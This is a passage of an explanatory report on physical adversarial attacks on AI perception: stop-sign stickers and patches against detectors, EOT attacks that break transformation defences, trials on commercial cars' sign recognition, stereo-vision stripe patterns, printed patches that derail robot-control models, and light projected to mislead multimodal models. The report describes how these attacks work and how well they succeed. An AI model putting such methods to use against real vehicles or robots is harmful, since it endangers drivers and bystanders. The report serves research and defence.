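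Lu and colleagues argued that a car needs a detector because it doesn't receive pictures already cropped to the sign. Cropping closely and resizing removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign first, and the boxes it draws are rarely exact, so an adversarial pattern would also have to work when it was off-centre. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 × 32 pixels, which might make them easier to fool.

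Lu and colleagues also found it puzzling that one pattern could fool a network from a continuous range of distances and angles, since adversarial examples must be rare among natural images for classifiers to be so accurate. They thought close cropping was a simpler explanation for the stickers' success. The EOT turtle is harder to explain this way, because its makers photographed it from all around.

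Eykholt and colleagues had designed their signs to fool classifiers, so the reply showed only that the attack did not transfer to detectors. An attack designed for a detector might still work, and Lu and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They said there was no evidence yet that anyone could fool a detector with a physical object.

### Fooling detectors

That evidence arrived within months, partly from three of the four sceptics. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made physical objects that fooled detectors. But they changed the stop sign so much that a rival group complained the following year that even people would find it hard to see.

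Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their sticker attack to make YOLO v2 miss a stop sign. This detector divides an image into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and considers five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. To hide the sign, the attack has to keep the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in every box, so the researchers minimised the highest of these probabilities. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation, because early versions had failed as soon as the sign changed position.

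They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. They started each video 30 feet from the sign and ended it when the sign left the camera's view. They also ran Faster R-CNN on videos of the same signs to see whether the attack transferred. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
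|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (attacked directly) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames even outdoors, so a majority vote across frames would also have missed it. But these percentages include any frames in which a detector would have missed a clean sign, and missed clean signs were a serious problem in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

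Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, dealt with this by placing a real stop sign beside the altered one. They used EOT to attack Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each one. They tried to make it mislabel all of these regions at once. They changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the word "STOP".

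They then drove towards the two signs from about 200 feet away. In a video of 405 frames, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame and the altered one in only one. It labelled the altered sign a person in 190 frames and detected nothing in the other 214. A second video, of 445 frames, showed a stop sign altered to make the detector label it a sports ball. Faster R-CNN never recognised it as a stop sign.

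The signs used in these drives had conspicuous patterns. In the indoor tests, the strong version of the "person" sign fooled the detector from 14 of 15 positions, but a fainter version fooled it from only two. All three strong signs failed at 60°, which the researchers attributed to not having simulated that kind of distortion. The attack also transferred poorly, as six of seven other detectors recognised the strong sign with no particular target label as a stop sign in all 15 photos.

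By the end of 2018, researchers had shown that an attack could fool a detector during most of a car's approach. They had full access to the detector, worked in controlled conditions and did not test commercial vehicles.

### From invisible changes to visible patches

Attackers had meanwhile largely stopped trying to hide the change. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a printed sticker instead of altering an existing object. The sticker could go anywhere in a scene and make a classifier report an object the attacker chose.

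To make the patch, they used a version of EOT that averaged over different background images, positions and changes in the patch's appearance. The classifier responded more strongly to the resulting pattern than to the real objects around it. They designed one patch to be classified as a toaster. When they put it on a table, the classifier labelled the whole photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that the patch changed the label from "banana", and that patches also worked in black-box tests.

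Like Sharif and colleagues' glasses, a patch changes only the pixels it covers, but it can change them completely. It is therefore much more likely to survive being printed and photographed than a slight change to every pixel. A patch is also easier to reuse than the glasses, which Sharif and colleagues had to design for each wearer. Brown and colleagues warned that someone could share a patch online for others to print, and that defences built for small perturbations might not stop it.

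Xu and colleagues, who kept to nearly invisible changes, identified distortion from the printer as the main obstacle to making them work on paper.

### Defences that transform the input

In the 2016 tests, JPEG compression and blur undid many of the iterative attacks, so a developer might defend a network by applying such a change to every image before classifying it. By early 2018, researchers had proposed several versions of this defence. Some compressed the image, reduced its number of colours or rebuilt it from pieces of clean images. Others resized it at random and added a border of random width, so that an attacker could not predict exactly what the network would receive.

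These defences worked against attackers who ignored them, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the defences failed when attackers included them in the optimisation.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against defences that transform the image at random. The attacker needs to know only the range of sizes and borders the defence might choose, and can optimise the image to work across that range. The developers of the random resizing defence had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack had left the network with an accuracy of 32.8%. EOT reduced this to 0.0% with an ε of about 8, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten of ten trials.

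Compression posed a different problem because it rounds values, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real compression at each step but computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing. Xu and colleagues later used the same approximation for a printer and camera. For defences that were both random and impossible to differentiate, Athalye and colleagues combined the two techniques. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest image-transformation defence they tested.

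They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. All these attacks used digital files, so they did not show whether a printed object could still defeat such a defence when photographed.

Both defences that held up as their developers had claimed were forms of adversarial training, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues. That method trains a network against small changes to every pixel, and Chen and colleagues were unsure whether it would help against large, visible changes like those on their stop signs.

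## Do physical attacks work on commercial cars, robots and current AI models?

Published attacks meant to hide road signs mostly fail on commercial cars, although two of them worked every time on one car's stop-sign function. Printed patches are much more effective against robots controlled by open research models. Evidence on physical attacks against multimodal language models is limited and comes from older, open models.

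### Four cars and thirty attacks

Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks could hide signs from these systems. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They did not name the four because of an agreement with the manufacturers, but they listed five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

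One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers tried three attacks on each function, each in two versions made on different open detectors, for 30 combinations in total. They had no access to the cars' software, so every attack had to transfer from those detectors to the cars. They drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

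Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, both on the same car's stop-sign function, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Those earlier rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on YOLO v2 had the lowest published transfer rate of the three, 18.9%, but was one of the two successes. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although it had previously worked on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

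None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. Errors in the rebuilt attacks are unlikely to explain the failures, because on the detectors they were designed for, the attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, against published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

The researchers estimated that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. They ran the tests on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park and measured only what the cars displayed. Even when a sign did not appear on the dashboard, the car or its driver might still have stopped.

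### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues suspected that many of the attacks failed because of a design they called spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past that spot. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

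With spatial memorization, a car needs only one brief detection, not the majority of video frames that Lu, Sibai and colleagues had in mind. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign must succeed only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability pᵢ independently of the others, then

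P(real sign stays hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 independent moments. The probability that it hides a real sign at all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign with the same 90% chance is almost certain to be detected at least once, because it would have to fail 20 times in a row to go undetected.

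Successes and failures probably come in runs, because neighbouring moments show the sign from almost the same position. This makes hiding a sign easier, and faking one harder, than calculated under the assumption of independence. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, both attacks would work 90% of the time. But hiding can never be more likely than success at the moment when the attack is least likely to work.

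A faster car also gives the detector fewer chances to see the sign. Covering 45 metres takes about 20 seconds at 5 mph, but only about three seconds at 35 mph. If each second gives one chance of detection, an attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign for the whole approach 73% of the time at 35 mph. The slow driving in the car park may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

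An attack can still fail if it is weak over one range of distances. The sticker attack worked against the detector it was designed for in at least 99.9% of frames taken from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but fell to an estimated 6.6% when Wang and colleagues allowed for spatial memorization at 25 to 35 mph. The same adjustment lowered the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks from 87.1% to an estimated 45.1%.

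They made similar estimates for a hiding attack and a fake-sign attack from the same earlier paper, using six research models that the attacks had not been made for. The estimates were 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the fake-sign attack. The researchers did not try fake signs on the four cars, so we can't tell from this study whether the cars are as easy to fool that way.

Spatial memorization cannot fully explain the failures. One car did not store signs, yet none of the six attacks on it worked. Two attacks did work, both on one of the three cars that stored signs. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the open ones the researchers used to make the attacks.

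### Stripes that distort distance

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does, and the distance follows from the size of the shift:

distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) / shift

The calculation works only if the program matches each point in one image to the same point in the other. Repeated patterns make this hard because one stripe looks much like the next. Suppose an object 20 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the images and has stripes 10 pixels apart. A program that matches each stripe to its neighbour may measure a shift of 30 pixels and place the object about 13 metres away.

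Sara Rampazzi's team and researchers at two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, and a small pattern in the right place could be enough to cause it.

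Unlike most of the attacks described so far, this one doesn't depend on a gradient or a particular network, which may be why it affects such different systems. An ordinary fence can have the same effect, even without an attacker. The team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and reject the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's announcement gives no success rates for the attack or the defences.

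### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and produces a robot's movements. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so an early mistake can disrupt the rest of the task.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test on a real robot in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They used OpenVLA-7B, an open model, to control a robot arm with a camera overhead, and stood a printed patch 18 cm square in the camera's view. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls.

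The attackers could query the model and use internal information from it, but could not change it or control the arm directly. They had to design the patch from the opening part of a task and then leave it fixed. The patch roughly faced the camera throughout, so the test gives little evidence about other angles.

In simulation, compressing or blurring the images hardly weakened the attack, unlike in the 2016 tests on iterative attacks. The attack made the robot fail 81.0% of the time without a defence, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blur.

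Like the 2016 experiment, the real-robot trials lacked a control. They did not test an unoptimised printed pattern of the same size, and any unfamiliar object in the workspace might confuse the model. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included this control in simulation, where a random patch lowered the success of five robot models by 7 to 33 percentage points. That effect is substantial, but smaller than the drops of 60 and 50 points on the real arm.

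#### Patches made without access to the target

An attacker may not be able to inspect the model that controls a robot. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the stop-sign sceptics, used OpenVLA-7B to make patches and then tested them on other models. Liu and colleagues did the same with FastWAM, a model that also predicts how the scene will change. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks in simulation. Each figure comes from 400 trials.

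| Patch | Made on | Model attacked | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | OpenVLA-7B | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.25% | not tested | 5.75% |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | OpenVLA-7B | π0 | 92.00% | not tested | 86.00% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% |
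| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 41.25% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 41.75% |

The first patch almost disabled OpenVLA-OFT, a model built from OpenVLA, but barely affected π0, which has a different design and training data. The second patch worked much better on π0 and also worked on LaWAM, a model published in 2026.

Position explains part of the difference, because a patch is much more effective directly beneath the object the robot has to handle than elsewhere in view. Liu and colleagues put theirs there, while Lu, Yu and colleagues kept theirs clear of the objects in the scene. When Liu and colleagues moved their patch to the lower right of the table, π0's success rate rose from 24.25% to 77.00%, about the same as with a random patch beneath the object. They also remade the earlier group's attack on FastWAM and placed it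 beneath the object, where it cut π0's success rate to 49.00%.

Both groups also printed their patches and disrupted real robots. Lu, Yu and colleagues repeated each of three tasks three times, and the robot failed every time. This demonstrates that the attack can work, but three repeats per task are too few to estimate its success rate reliably.

Most of these patches look like coloured noise. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures. In one version, the attacker could see only the movements the model chose in response to each image. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view and 86.0% with the adversarial one. Each patch took about 205,000 queries to make. Sending that many to somebody else's robot unnoticed would be hard, but running them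 on a copy of an open model would be easy.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it in view of a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. This was a single task, so it shows that the effect can carry over to hardware, but not how often it does.

### Multimodal language models

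Attackers can make current commercial models describe images incorrectly by altering the files, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did with GPT-5. Tests that alter the scene in front of the camera are much less advanced.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used a torch, a plastic sheet and a paper cut-out to shine a coloured triangle of light onto objects. They first tested the attack digitally, by adding such triangles to 300 image files. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures to written labels, correctly labelled 93% of the clean images and 11% of the altered ones. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, fell from 68% correct answers to 24%, and its successor LLaVA-1.6 fell from 64% to 26%.

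Those large falls all come from digital images. For the physical test, the researchers filmed real objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod and selected frames in which the models made mistakes. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase or a computer mouse for a remote control. In the labelling test, the share of misclassified frames varied considerably between CLIP models. These examples show that a torch can cause such errors, but not how often it would do so across a representative set of objects.

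The study tested only open models from 2024 or earlier, so its results cannot show whether the same light would fool the leading models of late 2026. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) covers 13 models, including newer ones such as Gemini-3-Flash, but its attacks on driving and robot scenes use altered image files and prompts. One attack adds a second image containing misleading text. This is the digital equivalent of a printed sign with readable false instructions, but it doesn't show how well such a sign would work through a camera.

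### Would a real attacker bother?

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. They argued that papers on defences had mostly been about abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem, and that researchers should first say what a plausible attacker wants and what they can do.

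The tests on commercial cars strengthen the objection. A cover hides the sign from every camera at all times, so spatial memorization doesn't protect against it. The published attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations. Faking a sign may be easier for an adversarial attack than hiding one, but an attacker could also put up an ordinary stop sign in the wrong place.

Covering a sign hides it from people too, and someone may report it, but a driver could still read a sign with Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti-like stickers on it. This advantage matters only if the attacker needs people to notice nothing wrong, and many of the most effective patterns are conspicuous.

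The objection is weaker for robots. An attacker who can reach the workspace could block the camera or remove an object, but either would be obvious, whereas a harmless-looking picture might stay in place for some time. A patch can also disrupt only part of a task. Liu and colleagues ran tasks with two objects and put the patch beneath the second. In 253 of the 290 failed trials, the robot still handled the first object correctly. This may be partly because the robot had finished with the first object before it reached the patch.

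Rampazzi replies that the weakness is a safety problem whether or not anyone exploits it. This argument is persuasive for stereo vision, because striped fences already exist, but less so for optimised patches, which are unlikely to occur by accident.

### Harm outside research

Researchers carried out all the physical attacks described here on vehicles, robots and objects they controlled. Wang and colleagues warn that attacks could cause missed signs, sudden braking and speeding, but they did not observe any such accidents. They reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer of the affected car.

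These experiments show that some attacks are possible, but not whether anyone has used one to cause harm. Such an attack could be hard to recognise. The real robot arm running OpenVLA-7B failed at its two tasks 28% and 42% of the time without any patch, so one more failure would not look suspicious. To tell an attack from an ordinary error, an investigator would probably need the camera footage or the patch itself.
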